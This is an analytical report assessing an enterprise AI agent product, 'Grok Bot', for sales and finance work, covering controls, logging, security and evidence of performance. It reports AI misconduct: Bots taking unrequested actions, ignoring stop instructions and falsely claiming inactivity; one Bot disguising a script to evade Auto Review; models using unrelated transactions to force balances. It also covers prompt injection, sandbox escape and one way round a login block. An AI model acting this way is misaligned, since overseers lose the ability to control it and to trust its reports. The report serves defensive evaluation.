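Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should control an entire payment process. Companies usually divide the power to approve a transaction, record it, handle the money and check the records. An employee who could do all four might send a refund to their own bank account, record it as Larkfield's refund and confirm that the books balanced. With the duties divided, that employee would need an accomplice. The division also catches honest mistakes, because a second person looks at the work.

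SpaceXSI's organisation chart partly follows this rule. One lead supervises invoices and another supervises the recording of payments, so neither oversees the whole process.

The pairings within each half are weaker safeguards. Someone who controlled both Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot could credit Larkfield's payment to another customer and then stop the reminders that would expose it. Someone who controlled both billing Bots could send an inflated invoice and then answer the complaint about it. Small accounting teams often have to combine duties like these, but they can compensate by having a third person review a sample of transactions.

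An organisation chart shows only who supervises each Bot. Whether SpaceXSI has separated the Bots' authority depends on the logins they use. According to SpaceXSI, a Bot has no identity or credentials of its own and normally acts as the employee who has signed in. It can never have more access than that employee, and the company can trace each action to a named person. But if one accountant signed five Bots in to the accounting software with the same login, the software would record all their work as one person's.

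SpaceXSI says that the shared connectors of team Bots, such as the five accounting Bots, may use a service account (a login that belongs to a system) instead of an employee's login. This can make the separation better or worse.

If the vendor gave Billing Bot a service account that could create invoices but couldn't record payments or issue refunds, the accounting software would block a refund even if a fraudulent email led the Bot to attempt one. This is a stronger safeguard than instructing the Bot not to issue refunds, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But if all five Bots shared one service account with full access, each could do anything in the accounting software, whatever its job description. The software's log might also show only the service account, not the employee who asked for the action.

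An employee who is a Manager of both Billing Bot and Cash Applications Bot can edit both, and so could alter both sides of the process without handling an invoice. A company that wants to keep billing and cash application separate needs different Managers for the two Bots, as well as different logins.

Separate logins also don't prevent both Bots from making the same mistake. Having a second person check an invoice works partly because two people are unlikely to misread a contract in the same way. Customers can't choose Grok Bot's models, so a company can't deliberately run Provisioning Bot and Billing Bot on different ones. If the 60-day term is in a badly worded amendment, both Bots may misread it in the same way. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two accountants, so a person should still read contracts with unusual terms.

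SpaceXSI's parent, SpaceX, is now a listed company, and American law requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. A newly listed company can wait until its second annual report, but by then SpaceX will need to know who authorised what. Grok Bot does not record BBots' actions by default, and when recording is turned on, it keeps the records for only 90 days. For a full year's history, a company would need to export those records or rely on the accounting software's log.

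### Who approves a refund?

Bains and colleagues say that each Bot has a "carefully scoped responsibility" and brings in staff when a task needs judgment or approval. Grok Bot's general safeguards can enforce part of this arrangement, but companies shouldn't treat an approval in the app as a second signature.

When an action needs approval, Grok Bot shows the employee the proposed operation and its inputs in the conversation. The employee can allow it once, deny it or choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for similar actions. This lets the employee stop the Bot if it has misinterpreted a request. It doesn't protect the company from an employee's improper request, because the employee who asks for a refund may also approve it.

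Auto Review doesn't fill this gap either, because it checks a Bot's actions against what the employee requested. It might well stop a refund that came from an instruction hidden in a customer's email, but a refund the employee requested would pass that check. An administrator could add a rule requiring approval for every refund, but the same employee could still give it.

The accounting software should therefore require the second approval. For example, it could hold any refund or credit above $500 until the Billing Lead released it under their own login. The Bot could still do most of the work by gathering the evidence and preparing the entry.

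SpaceXSI gives a useful example of what an approver should see. A Bot proposing a change to an advertising budget has to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected effect. For Larkfield, the Billing Lead would see the original invoice of $45,000, the corrected invoice of $40,500, and a credit of $4,500 for the discount Billing Bot missed, and could check these against the contract in a minute. "Always allow" would be a poor choice here because approving one sensible credit doesn't justify allowing later ones without review.

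Auto Review also doesn't check some things that can affect the books, such as what a Bot saves to memory. If a Manager told Cash Applications Bot to treat any difference under $500 as a bank fee, the saved instruction could affect hundreds of later matches, even though each one looked routine. A company should keep such limits in a written policy that someone outside the team reviews, and check the Bot's matches against it each month.

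These controls would be more urgent if the Bots paid suppliers. Most billing mistakes produce a wrong document, which the company can correct, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover. Refunds are the main exception, so it would be sensible to give the Bots authority over them last.

### Can the work grow faster than the staff?

Bains and colleagues write that the Bots let the company handle more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate". This modest claim allows for some hiring and would be true of many growing companies that have no agents. Ordinary subscription software sends recurring invoices automatically, so a company that doubles its customers rarely needs to double its accounting staff. To show that the Bots made the difference, SpaceXSI would need to compare invoices and payments per employee before and after it introduced them.

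Osmonbekov reported in early November that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users, but the accounting work doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to that number. A thousand individuals who pay automatically by card could create less work than one large customer with a negotiated contract.

In its September account, SpaceXSI makes a bolder claim about customer support, that tickets rose by 175% and the company hired nobody to handle them, when it "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". If hiring would otherwise have kept pace with tickets, the starting team had about 114 people. The estimate of 200 depends on what the company would have done without the Bots, which nobody can observe. Support is also a poor guide to accounting, because many customers ask the same questions and a wrong answer doesn't usually end up in the company's financial records.

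Microsoft offers a closer comparison. Its *Credit & Cash Collection* says that annual collections grew from $200 billion to more than $350 billion over several years, while the cost of collecting each dollar fell by 33%. These figures imply that the amount collected rose by at least 75% and the total cost by at least 17%. Microsoft says that AI agents now operate throughout the process. But cost per dollar also falls when customers receive larger bills, because collecting $2 million can take no more work than collecting $1 million, so cost per invoice would be a fairer measure.

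At Rokt's 70% match rate, the savings might not continue as a company grows. If a company receives 100 payments a day and its system matches 70, staff have to handle the other 30. At 200 payments a day, the same match rate leaves them with 60. To keep the number at 30, the system would have to match 85%. Rokt says its system improves as staff correct it, which could produce that increase. Otherwise, automation saves the accounting team a large amount of work once, and after that the number of unmatched payments grows as fast as the company does.

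## What could a company control, see and stop?

SpaceXAI announced access, network and audit controls in September without listing them, but Cursor's administrator guide, already online the day before, described the main ones. Administrators could switch Grok Bot on or off for the whole organisation, choose which connectors employees could use, limit which internet destinations the cloud computers could reach, and record what Bots did. The internet limits and the recording had no effect until an administrator set them up.

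By November, SpaceXAI had reserved most of these controls for Enterprise customers. On the cheaper Teams plan, administrators could not restrict the network or record Bots' actions, and they had no switch to turn Grok Bot off.

### The path of one request

Suppose an employee in accounts payable asks a Bot to compare an invoice in Gmail with the order on the supplier's website and draft a reply about any differences. The app on the employee's laptop does little more than send the request to Cursor's servers, which apply the company's rules and choose an AI model.

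The servers send a prompt to the model's provider, which may be SpaceXSI or another company. The model then returns an action, such as searching Gmail for the invoice. If the customer has Privacy Mode on, the provider does not keep the prompt or the answer, although it may store material that its abuse filters flag.

Gmail has a connector, so the search goes from Cursor's servers to Google. The servers hold a token that lets them use the employee's Gmail without the password. The model receives only the search results. The supplier's website has no connector, so the Bot opens it in a browser on the employee's cloud computer. The results of each action go into the next prompt until the Bot has a draft to show in the app.

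Company data can leave by two routes, the connectors on Cursor's servers and the cloud computer. A control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

Customers can't run Grok Bot on their own machines, and its cloud computers are all in the United States. By late November, SpaceXSI also offered to keep model processing and storage there, which doesn't help a European company that must keep its data in Europe.

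### One computer for all of an employee's Bots

Each employee gets a separate virtual machine in the cloud, with its own memory and kernel (the core of an operating system), and cannot reach a colleague's machine.

All of an employee's Bots share one computer, as Cursor wrote at launch and the company's November documentation confirms. When SpaceXAI announced a computer for each Bot, it may have meant that each has a separate screen. Copes writes in *A deep dive into Grok Bot* that the Bots still share files, logged-in sessions and browser cookies (the small files by which a website recognises someone who has signed in).

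One Bot can easily pick up a file that another has written. The Bots also share logins, so giving a Bot a narrow job doesn't narrow its access. If an employee signs an expenses Bot in to a bank, a prospecting Bot that reads strangers' websites overnight can use the same login.

*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that in October the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a technology company's chief executive, appeared in the company's Slack after his agents shared one cloud computer. This happened without an attacker, because a Bot that had something to post also had access to more than it needed.

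According to Cursor, deleting a Bot removes its profile, conversation and routines, but its files and logins can stay on the computer. An employee who deletes the expenses Bot also has to sign the browser out of the bank.

Cursor recommends creating a separate Cursor user for any work that needs its own computer and logins. A payroll manager could use one account only for payroll and another for everything else. This is awkward and may require a second seat, but the documentation describes no other way to put one person's Bots on different personal computers.

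Bots can also run commands and read files on the employee's own laptop through the desktop app. By default, the employee must approve each command. SpaceXAI recommends that administrators ban this laptop access unless there is a specific reason for Bots to work there. The company-wide setting starts at "Always allow", which leaves the choice to each employee.

### Which sites and applications can a Bot reach?

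The network policy is an administrator's setting for which internet destinations the cloud computers may reach. Without one, they can reach everything. By late November, an administrator could instead:

- block up to 50 named sites and allow the rest
- allow Cursor's default destinations and the company's own list
- allow only the company's list and whatever the computer needs to function

SpaceXSI warns that the option to block named sites, added since September, is "not a security boundary". It matches a site's name, so a request to the site's numerical address gets through. It should keep a Bot from opening an unsuitable site by accident, but it wouldn't stop a determined attempt to take data out.

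The two lists of permitted sites are stronger but don't suit every job. An accounting Bot may need only the accounting software, the bank and a few supplier portals, but Haggle Bot has to compare prices across many vendors, and Letz's prospecting Bots read whatever their targets have published. So the Bots that read the most material from strangers need the loosest network policy.

An administrator can set a separate policy for each group, so finance can have a stricter one than sales. But most of Grok Bot's other group settings can only give a group more freedom than the rest of the company. To stop only the finance department's Bots from acting on staff laptops, for example, an administrator would have to ban this for everyone and then allow it for every group except finance.

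If a company blocks the Salesforce connector, a Bot can still open Salesforce in its browser. Similarly, a strict list of permitted sites doesn't cover connectors to outside services, because those requests leave from Cursor's servers. To extend the list to them, an administrator has to turn on another setting, "Apply to MCP servers", and then add the address each connector uses, which for Gmail is not gmail.com.

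Even then, the network policy controls where data can go, not which data the Bot can send. A Bot that is allowed to use Gmail can email a customer list to anyone unless another control stops it.

All Grok Bot customers' cloud computers share a set of internet addresses by default. If a company lets those addresses through its firewall, it also lets in traffic from other customers' Bots. Those Bots would still need a login, but the address doesn't prove that a Bot belongs to the company.

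### Approvals and Auto Review

Auto Review, the separate model that checks risky actions, covers commands, connector calls, computer use, changes to routines, and work that a Bot passes to other agents. It can allow an action, refer it to the employee or block it.

In September, Cursor had Auto Review on by default, but each employee could turn it off, and administrators could only ask them not to. By 25 October, administrators could enforce its use, according to xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*.

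A company can write its own Auto Review rules, such as asking before any payment, but they apply only while enforcement is on. Enforcement is off until an administrator turns it on. While it is off, Team Bots also skip Auto Review entirely in chats where nobody can answer a request for approval.

"Ask first" rules take priority over rules that allow actions automatically. SpaceXAI suggests using "ask first" rules for external email, payments, accepting legal terms and releasing software. The first three cover most of the ways a sales or finance Bot could cause serious trouble.

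Companies can also write Team Rules, which every Bot receives as instructions. Cursor's example is "never move company data to personal accounts". Such a rule is worth including, but it relies on the model following it, so Cursor recommends Auto Review for enforcement.

SpaceXSI advises companies to combine Auto Review with controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, and it counts approvals among them. But approvals partly depend on one. A person makes the decision, but Auto Review often determines whether anyone is asked. If it misclassifies a risky action as harmless, the employee never sees a request.

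### Logins and saved cards

Employees who sign in to Grok Bot through the company's single sign-on can use the same identity provider, the service that checks the company's logins, to sign their Bots' browser in to other applications. Cursor compares this to setting up a new laptop. The company's usual rules apply, such as how long a session lasts before the employee must sign in again.

At launch, Bots handed the screen to the employee for logins and payments, and this was still the policy on 25 October. By 2 November, Bots could use logins and payment cards that employees had saved in Vault, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ*.

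The design handles passwords well. The model selects which saved login to use, and the system fills it in without showing the model the password, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it.

The company's pages contradict each other on whether the model can see saved payment cards. On 12 November, xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* said that the system filled in saved cards without showing them to the model. On 23 November, SpaceXSI said that in app chats the model could see a saved card's number and security code so that it could type them at checkout. The later page is probably right, since it is more specific and less flattering to the company.

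SpaceXSI adds that a Bot can fill in a saved card without approval each time, and that employees who want to approve every payment shouldn't save one. This is a large change from September, especially for a procurement Bot. An "Ask first" rule for payments should help, though a company would be wise to test it with a cheap purchase. A card with a low limit is safer because the bank enforces the limit whatever the Bot does.

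### What the logs record

A company can't rely on a Bot to report what it did. In November, the security company NewCore reported that two of its employees' Bots had made 31 requests in five days for data in calendars, email, Slack and GitHub. Neither employee had asked for this. Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026) reports that one employee told the Bot four times to stop acting on its own initiative. The Bot agreed but then made further attempts. When the employee asked about its activity on one night, the Bot checked twice and said it had been inactive.

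*Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* attributes the requests to background checks. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) describes such unapproved actions as part of the product's design. They may be connected with the feature announced on 2 November that lets Bots look for unfinished work and offer to do it.

NewCore sells a gateway that sits between agents and the accounts they use, so it benefits from this kind of finding. Two Bots at one company are also too small a sample to show how often Bots give false answers, but one false answer is enough to show that a company needs a separate record.

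Cursor keeps two kinds of records. The audit log covers administrative activity, which includes logins, changes to settings and access, new Bots, new connections to applications, and routines. Action Recording covers the Bots' work, including each tool a Bot used, whether it succeeded, and whether Auto Review or the employee allowed it.

Suppose a salesperson creates a Bot on Monday and connects it to Gmail, and on Wednesday the Bot emails a customer the wrong price. The audit log shows the Bot's creation and its connection to Gmail, but not the email. Action Recording shows that the Bot used Gmail's sending tool on Wednesday and who or what approved it, but leaves out the content of messages. To see the price, the company has to open the salesperson's sent mail.

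Action Recording shows even less about work done through the screen. It stores the addresses and titles of web pages, the number of actions and screenshots, and the length of the session, but no images, clicks or typed text. If a Bot enters the wrong quantity on a supplier's website, the company can see that the Bot spent 12 minutes there but not what it entered.

Other applications' logs can fill some of these gaps. But a Bot usually acts under its employee's login, so Salesforce may list the employee as having changed a deal even if the Bot did it. A company could compare the time of the change with the Bot's recorded actions.

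A company can do this only if it had already turned on Action Recording, which is off by default. The 90-day limit also applies unless the company has exported the records. The export uses OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data.

In October, xAI also described an optional export that included employees' prompts, Bots' replies, and the inputs and results of many connector calls. The export would have shown the wrong price. By 2 November the FAQ no longer mentioned it, so a company that wants the export would need to ask whether it still exists.

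An Enterprise customer can install its own monitoring software on every cloud computer. By default, Bots can run commands with full administrative rights on those computers, which might let a misdirected Bot turn the software off. An administrator can remove those rights.

### How to stop a Bot

An administrator can terminate an employee's cloud computer, which stops all the Bots working on it. This is useful when a Bot is doing something wrong, but it doesn't take away anyone's access. The disk is kept, and the employee's next session starts a fresh computer with the same files.

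If a salesperson leaves the company, the administrator has to remove them from the Cursor team or turn off Grok Bot for their group, and also end their sessions in the identity provider. The administrator may need to deal separately with websites that have their own passwords and with connectors, whose authorisation the company can revoke directly in Gmail or Salesforce. By November, administrators could also permanently delete computers and Grok Bot data for many people at once.

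SpaceXSI says that when an employee denies a proposed action, the Bot won't try it again until the employee sends another message. Denying an action stops the Bot more firmly than telling it in chat to behave differently, which NewCore's employee tried.

### What changed between September and November

| | 2 September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could switch off Auto Review? | Each employee | Each employee, unless an administrator enforced it |
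| When did network changes take effect? | When someone recreated or restarted the computer | Usually within a minute, or when a sleeping computer next woke |
| Could the company check data before it went to a model? | No | Yes, through a beta feature |
| Could it limit the choice of models? | Cursor followed the company's list by default, without a guarantee | No |
| Could it set a retention period? | No | Yes, at least 30 days for messages and computers, and 60 for Bots |
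| Who handled payment steps? | The employee | The Bot, if the employee had saved a card |

The faster network changes matter most in an emergency. In September, an administrator who blocked a dangerous destination had to restart every running computer before the block took effect.

The beta feature, called inference hooks, sends each request to a security server that the company or its supplier runs. The server can refuse the request before the model receives it. For example, a bank could refuse any prompt containing customers' account numbers. New hooks start in Shadow mode, which records the requests the server would have refused but lets them through. This is a sensible way to find bad rules, but the hook won't block anything until someone turns on blocking. Hooks check only what goes into the model, not what the Bot does next.

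A company can set old Bots, computers and messages to be deleted automatically after a period of up to a year. The owner of an unused Bot gets an email 30 days before it is deleted, but nobody gets a warning before old messages are deleted. A finance team that keeps its history of supplier disputes in a Bot's conversation could lose it unless the team saves a copy elsewhere.

By 2 November, a customer's list of permitted models no longer applied to Grok Bot. In September, customers could see which model had handled each request, but by late November SpaceXSI's usage pages showed only that Grok Bot had done the work. This is a serious problem for a company whose contracts restrict who may process its customers' data. SpaceXSI tells such companies to contact their account team.

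### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text an AI system reads to redirect the system. It works because a model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and may treat part of the material as an instruction.

A prospecting Bot might open a company's website to research its managers. The page could contain hidden text with instructions for AI systems to collect their users' customer lists and send them to an outside address. A chatbot without access to the list could do little with that instruction, but the Bot may have access through a CRM open in the same browser.

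SpaceXSI's first defence is to mark outside material as untrusted when it goes to the model. If the model follows the planted instruction anyway, Auto Review compares the resulting action with the employee's request. Sending out a customer list has nothing to do with researching managers, so Auto Review has a good chance of catching it. An attack that makes the Bot recommend a particular supplier would be harder to catch, because the employee may have asked for a supplier recommendation.

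The company also counts the network policy, approvals and the isolation of each user as protection. By default, the network policy allows every destination, so it provides no protection. Isolation protects colleagues, but not the employee whose Bot read the page. A customer that changes no settings therefore relies mostly on two models, one to ignore the planted instruction and another to detect when the first fails.

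SpaceXSI acknowledges that some risk remains, and it extends beyond office agents. In August, researchers at Adversa AI showed that planted text could make the Grok chatbot, a different product from Grok Bot, leak users' personal data. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) listed the flaw as unpatched. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) noted a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot the same week.

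*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* argues that developers can't fix the cause of prompt injection and can only steer models away from harmful actions. That description fits Auto Review well, but it fits less well with controls that limit what a misled Bot can do, such as a login that can't issue refunds. Cursor tells employees to limit Bots in this way by signing them in to accounts "sized to the task".

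### What security researchers found

Profero, an Israeli security company, published an assessment of Grok Bot in early November. It found eight weaknesses, according to וואלה's *סכנה* (2026). קאהאן's *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (2026) reports that a single malicious instruction could let an attacker break out of the Bot's restricted workspace and take control of the machine. From there, the attacker could reach connected services such as email and calendars, and keep access that the system's logs wouldn't show.

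An attacker controlling the machine is worse than a Bot making a single bad decision, because the attacker no longer needs the Bot and may never trigger approvals or Auto Review. All of an employee's Bots share a computer, so the attacker could also try every login that any of them had left there. An employee who signs in to fewer accounts leaves fewer logins to steal.

Profero says it reported the problem on 24 August, ten days before SpaceXAI opened Grok Bot to enterprises and described it as "secure by default". קאהאן reports that the weakness was still open more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. The delay is harder to excuse than the flaw, since new software often has flaws and SpaceXAI was able to release updates quickly.

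Grok Bot's competitors have had similar trouble. In July, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could escape from its virtual machine on the user's Mac and read files there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*. Grok Bot's virtual machine runs in a data centre, which keeps it further from the employee's laptop but puts the employee's logins on a machine the company doesn't control.

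Cursor's legal entity, Anysphere, holds certificates for managing information security and AI. Both cover Grok Bot, which may somewhat reassure a buyer. However, they certify how the organisation manages these risks, and Cursor was already citing them on 2 September, nine days after Profero's report. A security team would learn more by asking SpaceXSI which of the eight weaknesses it has fixed, and when.

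## How good is the evidence that the Bots do this work well?

There is good evidence that many people pay for Grok Bot, but much less that it does sales or finance work accurately. Most published results come from SpaceXAI's own staff. Outside testers were more candid, but their tests were small and mostly covered other kinds of work.

### How many companies use it?

In its September announcement, SpaceXAI wrote that "thousands of organizations" had adopted Grok Bot since launch. It named three: Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers; Supermicro, which makes servers; and ServiceTitan, whose software helps plumbers and other tradespeople run their businesses. The announcement quotes nobody at these companies and doesn't say how many of their employees used Bots or with what results.

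"Adopted" may not mean much here. Until that day, large companies could only join a waitlist, so most of the thousands of companies had presumably signed up through early access or plans for individuals and smaller groups. A company with 5,000 employees might be counted because three people in marketing had subscriptions.

The announcement also refers to "the [millions] of bots created in the past few weeks", with the square brackets in the published text. Writers often put brackets around a figure that somebody still has to check, so these were probably left in by accident. The figure is possible, since 400,000 people creating five Bots each would make two million. But creating a Bot takes a minute, and the total would include every Bot that somebody tried once and forgot.

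SpaceXAI said the heaviest use was outside engineering, but didn't say whether it measured people, messages or computing power. The claim is plausible, since programmers at these companies already had Cursor's coding tools, but it doesn't show much use in finance. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, listed IT, sales, marketing and engineering, but not finance, when she described business use to analysts in October, as Osmonbekov reported.

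Later figures show fast growth:

| Date in 2026 | Users | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Under 100,000 a day | Outside estimate |
| 20 September | About 155,000 a day | Outside estimate |
| Reported 23 September | More than 400,000 a week | SpaceX |
| Early October | 800,000 a week, all paying | SpaceX |
| 26 October | More than 600,000 a day | Outside estimate |

The September weekly figure comes from a company presentation in London, according to الإمارات اليوم's *وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف مستخدم* (2026). The daily estimates come from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and other sources, according to 凤凰网's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026).

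Comparing the daily estimates for 20 September, a Sunday, and 26 October, a Monday, exaggerates the growth of any product that people use at work. 凤凰网 also reports that daily use rose for 16 days in a row, which must include at least two weekends. Office software normally has fewer users on Saturdays, so either much of the growth came from personal use or the figures were averages over several days. The run also began at about the time SpaceXSI added Grok Bot to the X Subscription, so some of the new users may have got it as part of a package.

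The most useful figure for judging the enterprise offer would be the share of invited employees still using their Bots in October, but SpaceX's totals don't show it. If half of September's 400,000 users had left and 600,000 new ones had joined, the total would still have been 800,000. Shotwell called businesses the fastest-growing category, but that also reflects new arrivals rather than retention. Musk told analysts that people were using Grok more each week, but that average leaves out people who have stopped using it.

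SpaceX's accounts don't show how well the Bots work either. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI division, which includes income from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as well as from Grok and X. Even if 800,000 people had paid $30 a month for the whole quarter, Grok Bot would have brought in $72 million, about 1% of the total. Its revenue could therefore have doubled or collapsed without noticeably changing the division's results.

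### "2-3x more efficient"

The boldest performance claim comes from Bennett, the salesperson in SpaceXAI's August launch post who trusted a Bot to run his workflow unchecked. He said he felt "2-3x more efficient".

This is one employee's impression of his employer's product, and it leaves out the time he would need to check the work. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with a Bot, which makes the salesperson three times as fast. If checking the result properly takes another 15 minutes, the job takes 35 minutes and he is about 1.7 times as fast, which would still be a very good result.

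It is also unclear whether Bennett meant the workflow or his whole job. To make someone twice as efficient overall, a Bot would have to do work that now fills half their week, and need no attention. If the workflow takes up a fifth of the week, removing it makes the person only 1.25 times as efficient. Bots can also need considerable attention at first. In the same post, Emma, who works in operations, recalls checking on hers every 15 minutes.

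### The customer-support case

SpaceXSI's September account of its customer support is the company's most substantial evidence, because it describes a whole department and gives numbers. The Bot worked in the same applications as the staff, including Plain for support tickets and Linear for tracking faults.

The company handled a 175% rise in tickets without new staff, but those figures measure only workload and headcount. A support team can avoid hiring by answering late or badly, so a buyer would also need to know how long customers waited and how often they came back with the same problem.

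The size of the increase in tickets depends on the baseline. Cursor's and SpaceXAI's support teams merged on 14 August. Suppose one had been receiving 1,000 tickets a week and the other 600. Measured against the larger team alone, the merger would raise tickets by 60%, but it would also bring in the people who had been answering the additional 600. Questions from new customers about installing Grok Bot, however, would add to the combined team's work.

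SpaceXSI's estimate that it avoided 200 hires is harder to believe. It published the account 39 days after the merger, and few companies could recruit and train 200 support staff in that time. Without the Bot, SpaceXSI would more likely have had a long queue, some temporary help and a few hires.

The cost claim is stronger. SpaceXSI writes that other AI support tools charge a flat $1 to $4 per resolved ticket, while it has resolved tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30. This compares its own lowest costs with other companies' ordinary prices, and a customer paying for usage also pays when the Bot fails. But if a Bot used $0.25 of computing on each ticket and resolved only half of them, each resolution would cost $0.50, still well below $1.

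*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes a Bot that finds all the tickets caused by one fault and closes them together. On 18 September, a support engineer reviewed and approved a batch of 204 tickets, which the Bot then closed in about ten minutes.

Replying to those customers one by one would have taken hours. A bulk macro, which sends one prepared reply to many tickets at once, would also have been fast, but it gave the team much less control over who received the message. The Bot's main contribution was therefore choosing the right customers. Judging how well it did that requires knowing how many of the 204 had a different problem and how many affected customers it missed. If the ten minutes included the engineer's review, the engineer had about three seconds per ticket, enough to notice an odd subject line but little else.

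SpaceXSI evaluates every run of its support Bot, so it probably has the error rates an outside buyer would want. Publishing them would support its case better than another estimate of avoided hires. The procurement savings are easier to verify because a company can look for them in its invoices.

### What outside users found

*Grok Bot after 67 real jobs*, by the blogger VelvetShark, logs every task over five days whose outcome the blogger could check. The company's own accounts lack this kind of record. VelvetShark had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, every day since January and moved that agent's work to Grok Bot.

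| Result | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without help | 40 | 60% |
| Finished after help | 14 | 21% |
| Half-done | 5 | 7% |
| Failed or cancelled | 8 | 12% |

Grok Bot finished about four jobs in five and needed help with a quarter of those. VelvetShark also reports that 50 of the 67 jobs needed no intervention, but only 40 of those 50 were finished. The other ten stopped halfway, failed or were cancelled without anyone stepping in. A company that counts only interventions would record those ten as successes.

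X blocked the Bot from logging in because the request came from a data centre and looked automated. The blogger got round this by routing the Bot's traffic through a home internet connection, which a corporate IT department probably wouldn't allow. A sales Bot could have the same trouble with any site that blocks data-centre traffic, and so could a finance Bot on a supplier's portal.

Another Bot was supposed to read a post on X and published one instead. Twice, the cloud computer lost installed software without warning after an update or restart, and the Bots lost their network connection and access to the blogger's notes.

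Auto Review stopped about ten of the jobs, and VelvetShark thought it was right every time. In one case, a Bot had tried to disguise a script to get it past the review. When a data source broke, a research Bot reported the problem and waited instead of making up the missing numbers.

The blogger concluded that Grok Bot was ready for research, monitoring and work with files, but kept "anything that touches money" away from it. This supports using the Bots in sales more than in finance. A salesperson can use a research Bot that fails on one job in eight, provided the failures are obvious. An accounts team would need to know how many of the "finished" jobs contained mistakes, which the log doesn't record separately.

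One technically skilled user's 67 jobs also aren't representative of a sales department's work. Even if they were a random sample of office work, the 60% could be off by more than ten points in either direction by chance.

In *I Set Up Grok Bot as a QA Engineer*, Colantonio had a Bot test a live application. He founded TestGuild, a site for software testers, and has more than 25 years' experience in the field. He found the Bot useful for a smoke check, a quick test of whether the main functions work at all. The Bot couldn't judge whether the application followed the right business rules unless someone supplied them, and neither could any other agent he had tested this year.

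The same limit matters in billing, where a Bot can't spot a missing discount without the contract.

Latent Space, a technology newsletter, describes the set-up favourably. Its writer connected the support application Freshdesk by logging in through a browser, then created a Bot to check for new tickets every 15 minutes. This supports SpaceXAI's claim that people can start without technical knowledge, but an easy set-up is not evidence that the replies are good.

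### A moving target for benchmarks

In 2025, Salesforce's researchers published CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that scores AI agents on the same 19 kinds of sales, service and quoting tasks in a simulated company's CRM. The best agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when they received a single complete request, but only about 35% when they had to ask the user for missing details. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none from the Grok family.

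The same year, the accounting startup Penrose had Grok 4 and other models close a real company's books month after month. The better models did well at first, but small mistakes carried over into later months and grew. Some models used unrelated transactions to make the balances match.

Models have improved so much since then that these results are no guide to how a Bot would perform today. But they do suggest testing Bots on jobs with missing information and jobs that run for several months.

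A new score for a Grok model wouldn't show how well the Bots do this work either, because Grok Bot no longer depends on Grok alone. VelvetShark's Bots ran on Grok 4.6, which the blogger considered good enough for everyday work but weaker than the top models at hard reasoning and complex coding. The blogger also complained that Grok Bot, unlike OpenClaw, didn't let users choose the model. On 21 September, SpaceXSI (2026) released Grok 4.7. Constantin (2026) then reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that the service would start sending each task to whichever model suited it best, including competitors' models.

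Musk didn't say which tasks would go to which model. Automatic selection could well improve the results, and most salespeople don't want to choose a model. But it makes evidence go out of date quickly. A company that tested a Bot on contracts in September might have been using a different model for the same contracts in October, and couldn't tell from the September test whether the change helped.

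### Would enterprises choose SpaceX?

*Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, is sceptical. The article discusses the June agreement to buy Cursor but never mentions Grok Bot, so it probably predates the launch.

Forrester saw several advantages for SpaceX. SpaceX owns a data centre with 555,000 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic lease most of their capacity. It also trains its own model and has a constant supply of posts from X. Forrester considered the greatest benefit of the Cursor deal to be the roughly 50,000 enterprise clients it added, whose programmers already used Cursor's product. It called this only "a foot in the door", because programmers adopting a tool is different from executives choosing a supplier for the whole company.

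Forrester had doubts about nearly everything else an enterprise buys. It thought SpaceX lacked a full platform for building and running agents, the account teams and support engineers that large customers expect, and a convincing vision of how a company would run on agents. It also questioned whether Musk would stay interested in corporate software for a decade. All 11 of his xAI co-founders had left. Forrester advised watching SpaceX "as a signal, not a supplier".

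Grok Bot partly addresses this. Forrester had wondered whether SpaceX wanted large customers at all, and it evidently does. Grok Bot runs agents for work outside programming, and by November it had many of the administrative controls a large customer would ask for. Constellation Research saw it as part of SpaceX's push into enterprise business, which executives had discussed at length on the second-quarter earnings call.

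Forrester's concern about commitment has held up better. Between August and November, the company changed its own name, Cursor's name, the subscription plans and the models behind the Bots. Customers may like some of these changes, but a finance department choosing a system for five years would want fewer. SpaceX has the money to continue. It spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, and Musk told analysts that Grok Bot might end up using most of the division's computing power. He also said that SpaceX aimed to rent out about half of its capacity, so Grok Bot has to compete for chips with customers who pay well for them.

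Some users may not fully trust the product. Constantin mentions an early user, interviewed by Business Insider, who still used Grok Bot but hadn't connected it to his email. Many of the sales jobs in the company's examples would be impossible without that connection.

### A trial for a sales team

A company could answer most of these questions itself, but not within the two free weeks. For sales, a good test would be researching accounts and drafting first emails, because SpaceXAI promotes that job most and Wang and colleagues included it in the work they gave Account Intel Bot.

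Suppose a team has ten salespeople, each with 90 accounts they haven't yet contacted. Each salesperson uses the Bot for 45 of their accounts, chosen at random, and their usual method, including any AI tools they already use, for the other 45. Because everyone uses both methods, differences in skill between salespeople don't favor either one. If each salesperson works on five accounts of each kind a week, the trial takes nine weeks.

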